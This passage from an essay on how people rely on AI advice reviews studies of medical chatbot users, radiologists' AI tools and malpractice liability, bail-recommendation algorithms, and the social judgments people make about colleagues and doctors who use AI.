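When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time. People without a model chose the right care about as often as those using one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

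Some of the models' knowledge was lost in the conversations. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

Roughly half of the participants who saw a model suggest a relevant condition left it out of their final answer. On average the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. The study did not record what participants thought before they consulted the model, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. But the pattern suggests both underreliance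 and overreliance by people who could not tell good suggestions from bad ones.

The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can begin as a headache. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Nobody in the study was ill, and a person in pain might describe it more carefully or less carefully than the participants did. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with another language model playing the patient, its results barely predicted how real people did.

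Lay people also seem to have trouble recognising poor medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had GPT-3 answer them. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers, 56% of which counted as high and 44% as low. About 100 people then rated the trustworthiness of a selection of answers on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The high-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.26, the low-accuracy ones 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85. Participants said they were about equally likely to follow all three kinds.

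The doctors' low score is not as bad as it looks, because their answers were quick forum posts, some full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. An answer could also count as low accuracy if most of the physicians had marked it "maybe", so some of the low-accuracy answers may not have been very bad. This may partly explain why trust in the two kinds of AI answer differed by only 0.2 points.

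### What newer models change

These models are now old. GPT-3 predates ChatGPT, and Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) reports a small test in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies they were given, while the NHS's online symptom checker underestimated the urgency of one.

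OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, did much worse on a harder set of cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but rated 52% of all emergencies as less urgent than they were. It told some patients with failing breathing or a dangerous complication of diabetes to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. Its advice on borderline cases also shifted, usually towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. If the man with the headache types "my wife says it's just stress", the assistant may repeat her opinion as its own advice.

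None of these tests involved conversations with members of the public. In Bean's study, the models also did well alone, but participants lost most of the benefit in conversation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient says and the information a model needs. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, and the paper cites a classic study in which the referral letter and history alone led to the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

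Medical knowledge probably helps people make better use of a language model's advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with a language model and 32.4% without one.

A chatbot could also take a patient's medical history. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. People using a chatbot at home also have no physician watching the conversation.

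### Who checks the answer at home

People who use AI at home sometimes have someone who can check its advice. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients in China, found that people often used language models to prepare for a doctor's visit and then to manage their recovery. The doctor can correct the model's mistakes at the visit.

But the assistant's answer may determine whether the man ever sees a doctor. If it wrongly tells him to go, a doctor examines him and he has wasted a morning, but if it wrongly tells him to stay at home, he misses the examination that might have caught the mistake and may never find out about it. In a hospital with routine second readings, another radiologist looks at the scan whatever the AI advised. The same error rate is therefore more dangerous at home than in such a hospital when the errors tend to be falsely reassuring, as ChatGPT Health's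 did in emergencies.

There is little evidence about how often people follow such advice in practice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were. In one study it covers, the tool recommended unnecessarily urgent care in only 10 of 126 cases. Of the users in those cases, 60%, or about six people, said they intended to follow the advice, but they did not report whether they had.

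Chatbots usually come with a warning such as "AI can make mistakes", which is easy to add and leaves the checking to the user. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that telling people about a risk doesn't reliably change how they judge it or what they do. Warnings tend to work better when they explain why the risk might be higher for the decision at hand. For example, a user asking about a headache would learn more from a note that the assistant cannot judge it without knowing how suddenly it began than from a general warning.

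### Factual and social questions

People also choose between an AI and a person based on what they want to know. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, gave 102 Colombian university students 30 short scenarios in which they needed guidance, some about facts and others about relationships. For each scenario, students moved a slider between an AI such as ChatGPT and a human, and the software recorded their choice and how long it took.

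The researchers analysed the results with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. Imagine a point moving between two boundaries, one for each option. The person chooses whichever option's boundary the point reaches first. In each short interval of time $dt$, the point's position $x$ changes by

$$dx = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise and $v$ is the drift rate, the average speed and direction of movement. Here a negative drift rate means movement towards the AI and a positive one means movement towards the human.

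The model has three other main quantities. The starting point $z$ represents a lean towards one option before the person considers the question, with 0.5 being neutral. The distance between the boundaries, $a$, represents caution, because a wider gap takes more evidence to cross. The third is the time spent on things other than deciding, such as moving a hand. Choices alone could not show whether a student always leans towards AI or does so because of a particular question. Response times help because an initial lean mostly affects quick decisions, while drift affects slow ones too.

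The average drift rate was −1.26 for factual questions and +0.70 for social ones. If both boundaries were 1.5 units from the starting point and there were no noise, the point would reach the AI's boundary in 1.5/1.26 ≈ 1.2 seconds on a factual question, and the human's in 1.5/0.70 ≈ 2.1 seconds on a social one. The starting point was 0.52 for both kinds of question, so the students had almost no general preference for either adviser. They were slightly more cautious about social questions ($a$ = 3.37, compared with 2.94 for factual ones).

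The reversal is fairly convincing. The AI was always on the left, but a habit of moving the slider left would have affected both kinds of question, so it could not make the preference change direction. The other check is weaker. The authors cite a correlation of 0.736 between the drift rates and the students' slider positions as support for the model. But they estimated the drift rates from choices made with the same slider, so the two were bound to agree to some extent.

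The students also chose an adviser without seeing any advice, and their choice had no consequences. This may be why the result seems to conflict with the experiment on ethical dilemmas, in which lay people picked an AI's advice more often than a human's. People may expect an AI to be bad at personal questions and still like its answer when they read it.

Many health concerns raise both factual and social questions. "What causes a headache behind one eye?" is factual, but "Am I making a fuss?" is partly about what other people will think. If the students' pattern holds more widely, the man will ask his phone the first question and his wife the second. The radiologist's tool, by contrast, answers only narrow factual questions.

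### Asking for advice and letting an AI act

A person can reject an AI's advice, but when the AI acts for them, they may not see its decision until it is too late to refuse. RAIR and RSR do not apply in that case, because the person only decides whether to hand over the task and makes no final decision after seeing advice.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how 121 people in the US and UK chose an AI adviser to consult and one to act for them. Participants first read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. For each of six new tasks, including replying to a hostile comment, dividing a charity donation and screening job candidates, they then chose which adviser they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They could answer "none" to either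 question.

Participants turned down all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting. The tasks were identical, so their content cannot explain the 26-percentage-point difference (95% confidence interval 19.8 to 32.2). When the AI would draft a message that participants could edit before sending, they refused in 27% of choices. This rate falls between the other two, but the comparison is less reliable because the messages were replies to friends and not part of the same six tasks.

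People were only slightly more likely to refuse to let an AI act in choices affecting others than in choices about their own lives. They refused in 37% of choices about their own relationships and 40% of choices about job candidates, donations and content moderation. People with stronger personal values were more likely to refuse an AI's advice and drafts, but not significantly more likely to refuse to let it act, perhaps because so many people already refused that.

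When participants chose whom to ask about a dilemma, they most often picked the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. That preference disappeared when they chose advisers for the new tasks. A contrary adviser is useful to someone who is still deciding, but less useful when it is about to act for them, for example by sending an email. But participants could see the advisers' answers only in the first part, so the change may have had other causes.

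The refusal rates come from imagined tasks, so participants saved no effort by delegating, as they would with real tasks. Even so, they were willing to let an AI act in 62% of choices.

### The radiologist and the phone user

The two cases differ on the first five features. They may not yet differ on the sixth, but they could soon, as the assistant becomes more able to act.

| Feature | Radiologist with a scan-reading tool | Man with a phone assistant |
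|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A missed tumour could cost a patient's life, and a false alarm means more tests | Usually a wasted visit or a few more days of pain, but occasionally his own life |
| Time available | Minutes, with a queue of other scans | As long as he likes, unless the headache is an emergency |
| Who else checks | A colleague or second reader, and the patient's other doctors | A doctor, but only if he decides to see one |
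| How advice arrives | Unasked, as a flag on the scan | On request, and shaped by what he types |
| Kind of question | Narrow and factual: is this area a tumour? | Partly factual (what is causing this?) and partly personal (am I making a fuss?) |
| Advises or acts | Advises, and she signs the report | Advises, though an assistant with access to his calendar might also book the appointment |

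## Who answers for a mistake

Responsibility for errors can change what people do with AI advice even when their opinion of the AI's accuracy stays the same. The radiologist looks again at an area her tool has flagged and decides that it is almost certainly an old scar. Unlike the man with the headache, she could have to explain to a lawyer why she ignored the warning if she is wrong, so she may still order a follow-up scan.

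### The threshold for ordering a test

A simple model illustrates this, though real doctors surely don't calculate this way. Suppose the radiologist thinks a patient has a disease with probability $p$. A further test costs $C$, which includes money, time and the patient's discomfort. Missing the disease costs $L$. If the test always finds the disease, and finding it avoids the whole loss, then testing costs $C$ and not testing costs $pL$ on average. She should order the test when

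$$pL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

With $C = 1$ and $L = 20$, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

Now suppose that missing a disease the AI had flagged costs her an extra amount $D$ in damages, legal fees and months of worry. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C}{L + D}.$$

If $D = 20$, it falls to 1/40, or 2.5%. Suppose she has studied a patient's flagged scan carefully and puts the chance of disease at 3%, which already includes what she learned from the flag. She would send the patient home if only the patient's interests counted, but with the legal loss added she orders the test.

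Defensive medicine is care that doctors give mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In the model, this means testing patients whose chance of disease is between 2.5% and 5%. Testing 1,000 patients at 3% costs 1,000 units and finds 30 cases, which spares patients a loss of 600 units. The tests cost more than they are worth to patients, but they also spare the radiologist 600 units of legal loss, so she still gains by ordering them. A doctor who put the patient's loss from a missed disease at 40 units instead of 20 would order the same 1,000 tests for the patients' sake, so defensive medicine is hard to identify from a doctor's orders alone.

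Liability can also discourage tests. If a miss is easier to defend in court when the AI also found nothing, the radiologist risks less by trusting the all-clear, so her threshold for ordering a test rises. Both effects push her towards the AI's answer. They should raise her RAIR, because she corrects more of her own misses, and lower her RSR, because she gives way to more false alarms.

### What mock jurors decide

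Fear of lawsuits is common among radiologists. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named it as a source of stress. It is harder to establish whether ignoring an AI adds to the risk of being sued, because there are few legal precedents and most malpractice cases settle out of court. Researchers have therefore presented members of the public with hypothetical cases.

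Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, led one such experiment with 1,334 US adults, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 (2 Minute Medicine, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied what the AI had found. When it had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). In both cases, fewer participants sided with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was wrong.

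The radiologist's error and the patient's injury were the same either way, so jurors were not punishing a worse outcome. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

The jurors had some reason for this, because if software could find the bleed, perhaps a competent radiologist should have found it too. But hindsight probably made the miss look worse than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and the jurors can see it. An AI flag marks the abnormality in advance, and some hospitals keep those flags permanently on the stored images.

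Jurors also see the one flag that was right but none of the false alarms the radiologist correctly dismissed that month. If a tool flags 100 scans and 90 are clear, its false discovery rate (the share of its flags that are false alarms) is 90%, and dismissing a flag is usually correct. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when Bernstein's team told them how often the AI erred.

How the radiologist works with the AI also affects whether people fault her for a mistake. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, in which the team gave each of 282 people one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In one version, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then read it once. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. She missed the bleed in both versions. Nearly 75%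 of participants said she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that 22-point difference would be about 11 points either way, so the effect is probably real but could be modest. The result is also a little strange, because the second radiologist had an extra chance to find the bleed and still missed it. Participants seem to have given her credit for effort, or for forming her own opinion first. If the 20 units of legal loss in the model reflect a 75% chance of losing in court, cutting that chance to 53% reduces the loss to about 14 units and raises the threshold from 2.5% to 2.9%. That would remove only some defensive tests, and the second reading takes time.

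Reading first without the AI has another benefit, because it gives the hospital the first decision it needs to calculate RAIR and RSR.

Reading a short case differs greatly from sitting through a trial with lawyers and expert witnesses. AJMC (2026), the website of a managed-care journal, adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. A bigger gap is that these experiments studied jurors rather than doctors. To test whether liability changes reliance, researchers could give radiologists the same scans and AI flags, and tell half of them that every dismissed flag will stay on the patient's record.

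### Accepting and rejecting treatment advice

Malpractice law favours standard care, so legal scholars once worried that a doctor who followed an AI's unusual recommendation would be in more legal danger, and that doctors would avoid useful AI as a result. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this idea in March 2020 on a representative sample of US adults. They analysed 1,356 responses after excluding about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

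Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor received an AI's advice on her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability.

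Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults. They also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The average ratings were:

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
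|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

The table shows that in 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended something else, a difference of 1.22 points. For the nonstandard dose, the AI's support also raised the score by 1.22 points. Giving standard care raised it by only 0.68 points, whatever the AI had advised. Participants therefore cared whether the doctor gave standard care, but they cared more whether the doctor had followed the AI.

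Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication, and the pattern is the same. But the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect. The two studies worded their questions slightly differently and excluded different people, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a hospital lawyer should not assume that jurors will punish a doctor for rejecting AI advice as severely as the 2020 figures imply.

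The German physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it. Being judged by experts apparently does not remove the pressure to follow an AI.

Both studies describe only cases that ended in harm, so a doctor who rejected the AI's advice seems in hindsight to have rejected good advice. A real doctor has to decide before she knows the outcome. If she is confident that the AI's dose is dangerous, rejecting it is her best protection against a lawsuit, because an unharmed patient has little to sue over. Tobia and colleagues make the same point.

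### Judges and public blame

The best evidence that blame changes real decisions comes from bail hearings. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 cases in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Court officers used a points system to classify each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high, and could tell the judge the result. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges require no money for the release of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The points system stayed the same, and judges could still override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

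Release without money bail became about 50% more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Some of the increase may have come from better information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, though Albright estimates that they had already used it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, and judges could easily have seen that these people were low risk without an algorithm.

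Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a lenient mistake less damaging to the judge. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that only lenient mistakes are visible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can know whether a defendant in jail would have behaved well outside. After the new law, a judge could partly blame the legislature for a bad release. In the doctor's model, $L$ fell, so the judge needed a higher risk of misconduct before requiring money bail.

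The figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was slightly less trouble than giving a reason for disagreeing. These motives have little to do with blame, but they would also change decisions without changing beliefs about risk.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared bail judges who faced a competitive partisan election with judges who did not. Just before the election, the judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow the algorithm when it recommended detaining a high-risk defendant. Shortly afterwards, their decisions returned to normal. They probably followed it more because they had more to fear from a visible mistake before the election. A change in their opinion of the algorithm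 is an unlikely explanation, since an algorithm does not become more accurate when an election is near.

Defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny did not clearly improve the judges' decisions. This is weak evidence that scrutiny doesn't help, though. The data of Angelova and colleagues cover 38,953 hearings, but only 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election, and the algorithm recommended detention in just 20% of cases. Detaining an extra tenth of those defendants would have meant detaining another 2% of all defendants, which could have lowered total misconduct by at most 2 percentage points. Still, the study doesn't support the hope that public pressure will teach judges when to trust an algorithm, because the pressure made them follow one kind of advice more often and the effect soon wore off.

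### Proposals to shift liability

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under the proposal, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they had required doctors to use a particular product. AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that one of the Association's concerns is that a doctor may have no way to check what a recommendation is based on. For example, an AI might suggest a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results.

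Contracts can also leave doctors with the blame. After a death in Alabama involving software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The Association's October 2026 framework targets a different contract term, the indemnification clause, which makes one party cover another's legal losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems.

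One argument against shielding doctors from liability is that they are the last people who can stop a bad recommendation from reaching the patient. The state medical boards' policy holds physicians responsible partly for this reason, or at least this is the most persuasive defence of the policy. Doctors with no liability at all would also have less reason to check the recommendation. Few people would make doctors solely liable, though. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly, and that developers might too.

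The threshold model shows how this could harm patients. Suppose 8 of the 20 units lost in a miss are legal costs, and a shield removes them whenever the AI also missed the disease. The threshold for ordering a test after an all-clear then rises from 5% to 1/12, or 8.3%. A radiologist who puts a patient's risk at 6% would have ordered the test without the shield, but with it she accepts the AI's all-clear.

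Such a shield would also do little to reduce defensive medicine. In Bernstein's cases the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it, so the product injured nobody and the protection would not obviously apply. The shield could even increase defensive medicine, because following the AI would become legally safer while overriding it would carry the same legal risk as before. To reduce defensive tests, a law would have to protect doctors who override an AI for a sound reason recorded at the time.

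The Association's demand for performance data may therefore help more than the shield. With that data, a radiologist's lawyer could show the jury how often a tool raises false alarms, the kind of evidence that made Bernstein's participants more lenient. But the device makers' trade group wants US regulators to avoid monitoring products already in use if doing so adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

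### When the user bears the harm

The man with the headache faces no legal loss. If the assistant tells him to see a doctor and he stays at home, nobody can sue him or demand his reasons. His threshold is $C/L$ whatever the assistant says, and he bears the harm of either mistake himself, whether a wasted morning or an untreated illness. The radiologist decides for a patient. The patient suffers most of the harm from a miss, but the radiologist bears the extra legal loss, so her threshold can move away from what is best for the patient.

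His mistakes are more likely to come from $p$, because he doesn't know how often a headache like his is dangerous. A falsely reassuring answer might lower his estimate from 6% to 2%, below a 5% threshold. Holding him to account would not give him the missing knowledge. The one clear benefit of the radiologist's fear of a lawsuit is that it makes her look twice at a warning she would like to dismiss, and he lacks that benefit too.

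If the assistant's advice injures him, he can sue only a company, not a doctor. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. A lawsuit might compensate him later, but it does not help him decide tonight whether the headache can wait.

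## What colleagues do and approve of

A radiologist may never be sued, but her colleagues see how she works every day. Suppose most of them look at the AI's flags before reading a scan, but they all admire an older consultant who finds tumours without help. The descriptive norm (what others do) makes her more likely to use the tool, while the injunctive norm (what others approve of) makes her less likely to.

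### Regret about breaking with the group

One reason to do what others do is that a mistake feels worse when nobody else would have made it. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) tested this in *Would I regret being different?* with 245 people in the UK. Each read a story in which they had just joined a consulting firm, had to write a market analysis, and were unsure how to start, so they walked around the office to see how others worked.

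The researchers varied three things: whether the others usually asked an AI tool or a senior analyst for advice, whether those others were colleagues or the participant's manager, and whether the participant then asked the AI or the analyst. This gave eight versions of the story (a 2×2×2 design), and each participant read one. In every version the client was disappointed with the report. Participants then rated their regret on a scale from 1 to 5. Combining the manager and colleague versions gives these averages:

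| What others usually did | Regret after asking the AI | Regret after asking the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the analyst | 4.32 | 3.19 |
| Asked the AI | 3.90 | 3.25 |

People regretted asking the AI more than asking the analyst, whatever the others did. But the difference shrank from about 1.1 points to about 0.7 when asking the AI was the norm (p = 0.009).

The office norm affected how participants felt about using the AI, but it made little difference to those who asked the analyst. They felt hardly any worse in an office full of AI users than in one where everyone asked the analyst. Consulting an experienced human is apparently easy to defend in any office. It also leaves someone to blame, and participants who asked the analyst against an AI norm often blamed the analyst.

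Going against the norm added about 0.2 points of regret on average whether the manager or the colleagues had set the example, with no significant difference between the two. But with only 22 to 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The manager's role also had little chance to matter in the story, because participants learned only what the manager did, not what the manager thought of people who did otherwise.

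Kornowicz and colleagues adapted their design from Bogard and Shu's *Algorithm aversion and the aversion to counter-normative decision procedures* (2022). They report that Bogard and Shu found that going against the norm caused more regret than choosing an algorithm did, and that people preferred the algorithm when it was the norm. In Kornowicz and colleagues' own experiment, choosing the AI added more than three times as much regret as going against the norm (0.89 points versus 0.25), and the norm reduced the aversion to AI without reversing it. The two teams measured regret differently, and Bogard and Shu used decisions about medicine and sport instead of a consultant's report. Norms may well matter more when the stakes are higher, but the experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

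Regret is also only indirect evidence about reliance. The participants did not choose whom to ask and learned only about a failure, but people tend to avoid choices they expect to regret. More direct evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Alexander, Blinder and Zak, which Kornowicz and colleagues cite. Seeing that other people used an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. This is social proof, the tendency to do what we see others doing.

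### A chest X-ray tool in Singapore

Doctors describe the same influence at work. In January 2025, a public clinic in Singapore started running its chest X-rays through an AI tool. If the tool rated an X-ray normal, the patient's doctor could act on it without waiting for a radiologist. X-rays it rated abnormal went to the front of the radiologists' queue. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, interviewed 20 of the 31 doctors who had used the system.

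One doctor spoke of a "herd effect" and said she might stop using the tool if many of her colleagues didn't use it. Another said he wanted to use it more if the rest of the team found it useful. Doctors also shared stories of its successes, such as a collapsed lung it detected early enough for the patient to be treated quickly.

Copying colleagues is partly a sensible way to learn. One doctor at the clinic estimated that he ordered two chest X-rays in a day of more than 40 patients, so he would need months to judge the tool's accuracy from his own cases. His colleagues' experience gives him a larger sample, but probably a skewed one, because doctors are more likely to talk about a dramatic rescue than a false alarm. False alarms were common at the clinic's settings, where the tool wrongly rated about 28% of normal X-rays as abnormal (a specificity of 71.7%).

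Approval from their institution and senior staff also mattered a lot to the doctors. One found the tool more credible "when the whole institution has put weight behind it", because he assumed that the institution had added safeguards. Another complained that when senior people tell staff to do something, nobody asks why. This seems to conflict with the consulting experiment, in which the manager's example had no more influence than the colleagues'. But besides setting an example, a clinic that introduces a tool tests it, tells staff that it wants them to use it, and takes some of the responsibility. Radiologists' approval also mattered, since they had taught many of these doctors to read X-rays.

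Not all the doctors went along with their colleagues. One pointed out that a widely used tool can still be wrong, and that she would be the one who had to call the patient back. Going along was also fairly safe, because a radiologist still reported every X-ray, usually by the next day. The doctors might have been less willing to follow their colleagues without that protection.

In these interviews, doctors described what they believe influences them, which may differ from what actually does. They could also have softened their criticism because the interviewer was a family doctor, the interviews took place at the clinic, and a researcher who had overseen the tool's introduction sat in on two sessions.

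### What people think of colleagues who use AI

A worker can see colleagues using AI and still not know whether they respect people who use it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which found that workers expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI, and that colleagues do think less of them. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

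In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used. This reluctance also matters for descriptive norms, because colleagues will underestimate how common AI use is if many workers hide it.

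In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. Needing help does not by itself explain these ratings, because employees who got help from another source were not rated as harshly.

The other two experiments show when the penalty disappears. In one, 1,718 people played hiring managers and earned more if they chose a candidate who performed well. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the other, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. They considered AI users less suitable for the manual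 tasks but slightly more suitable for the digital ones.

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that the type of task also mattered. People who used AI to write personal messages seemed less caring, less authentic and lazier, even when they were honest about it and finished the message themselves. Using AI to write code or organise a schedule attracted much less criticism. A personal message, unlike a schedule, is partly a way of showing that the sender took some trouble.

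But people who use AI for a suitable task can still be judged less competent. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers to evaluate the same computer code. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found that the employee's age and gender made no difference. Perhaps believing that an engineer used AI gives reviewers a reason to act on doubts they already had about women and older engineers, and perhaps those doubts are stronger in software than in the mix of jobs that Reif's participants read about.

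All of these evaluators were judging strangers. A manager who has watched someone work hard for ten years would probably not change her opinion of them because of one AI-assisted report, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker between people who know each other.

### What clinicians and patients think of doctors who use AI

Clinicians can rate a physician's skill much lower when the physician uses AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, recruited 276 clinicians from the Johns Hopkins hospitals, most of them physicians, in August and September 2024. Each read about a physician who recommended a new drug to a patient with diabetes, and rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the physician used no AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to verify a decision,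 and 3.79 when the physician used it as the main tool for making the decision.

The low rating for the physician who relied mainly on AI is understandable, since someone who hands over a decision may be less able to make it. The middle rating is harder to justify, because that physician made a decision in the usual way and then checked it, which the first physician did not do, and was still rated almost a full point lower.

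The same clinicians considered AI useful. They rated its value for making accurate assessments at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and gave 4.96 to a version customised for their own institution. A hospital could therefore find that its staff welcome AI even though nobody in a department wants to be seen using it. The sample was self-selected from a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, so the size of the penalty may differ elsewhere.

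Patients also mark doctors down. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor. For some participants it said nothing about AI, and for others it said that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Ratings were on a five-point scale:

| What the advertisement said | Competence | Willingness to make an appointment |
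|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.85 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.15 |

Participants also found the doctors who used AI less trustworthy and less empathetic. These differences are much smaller than the ones among clinicians, but even using AI for paperwork lowered the ratings. The man with the headache might ask his phone for a diagnosis and still avoid a doctor who admits to doing the same, perhaps because he would be paying the doctor for a second opinion that his phone can't give him.

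Patients, like the clinicians, care how the doctor uses AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted or analysed features of the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second, with 570 people, this difference appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor assessed the images alone first. The mock jurors who judged radiologists more leniently for reading a scan before seeing the AI's result seem to have had a similar preference.

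The type of AI support did not significantly change people's willingness to follow the doctor's advice in either experiment. Patients may therefore think somewhat less of a doctor but still follow the doctor's advice.

### When an evaluator can see who followed the AI

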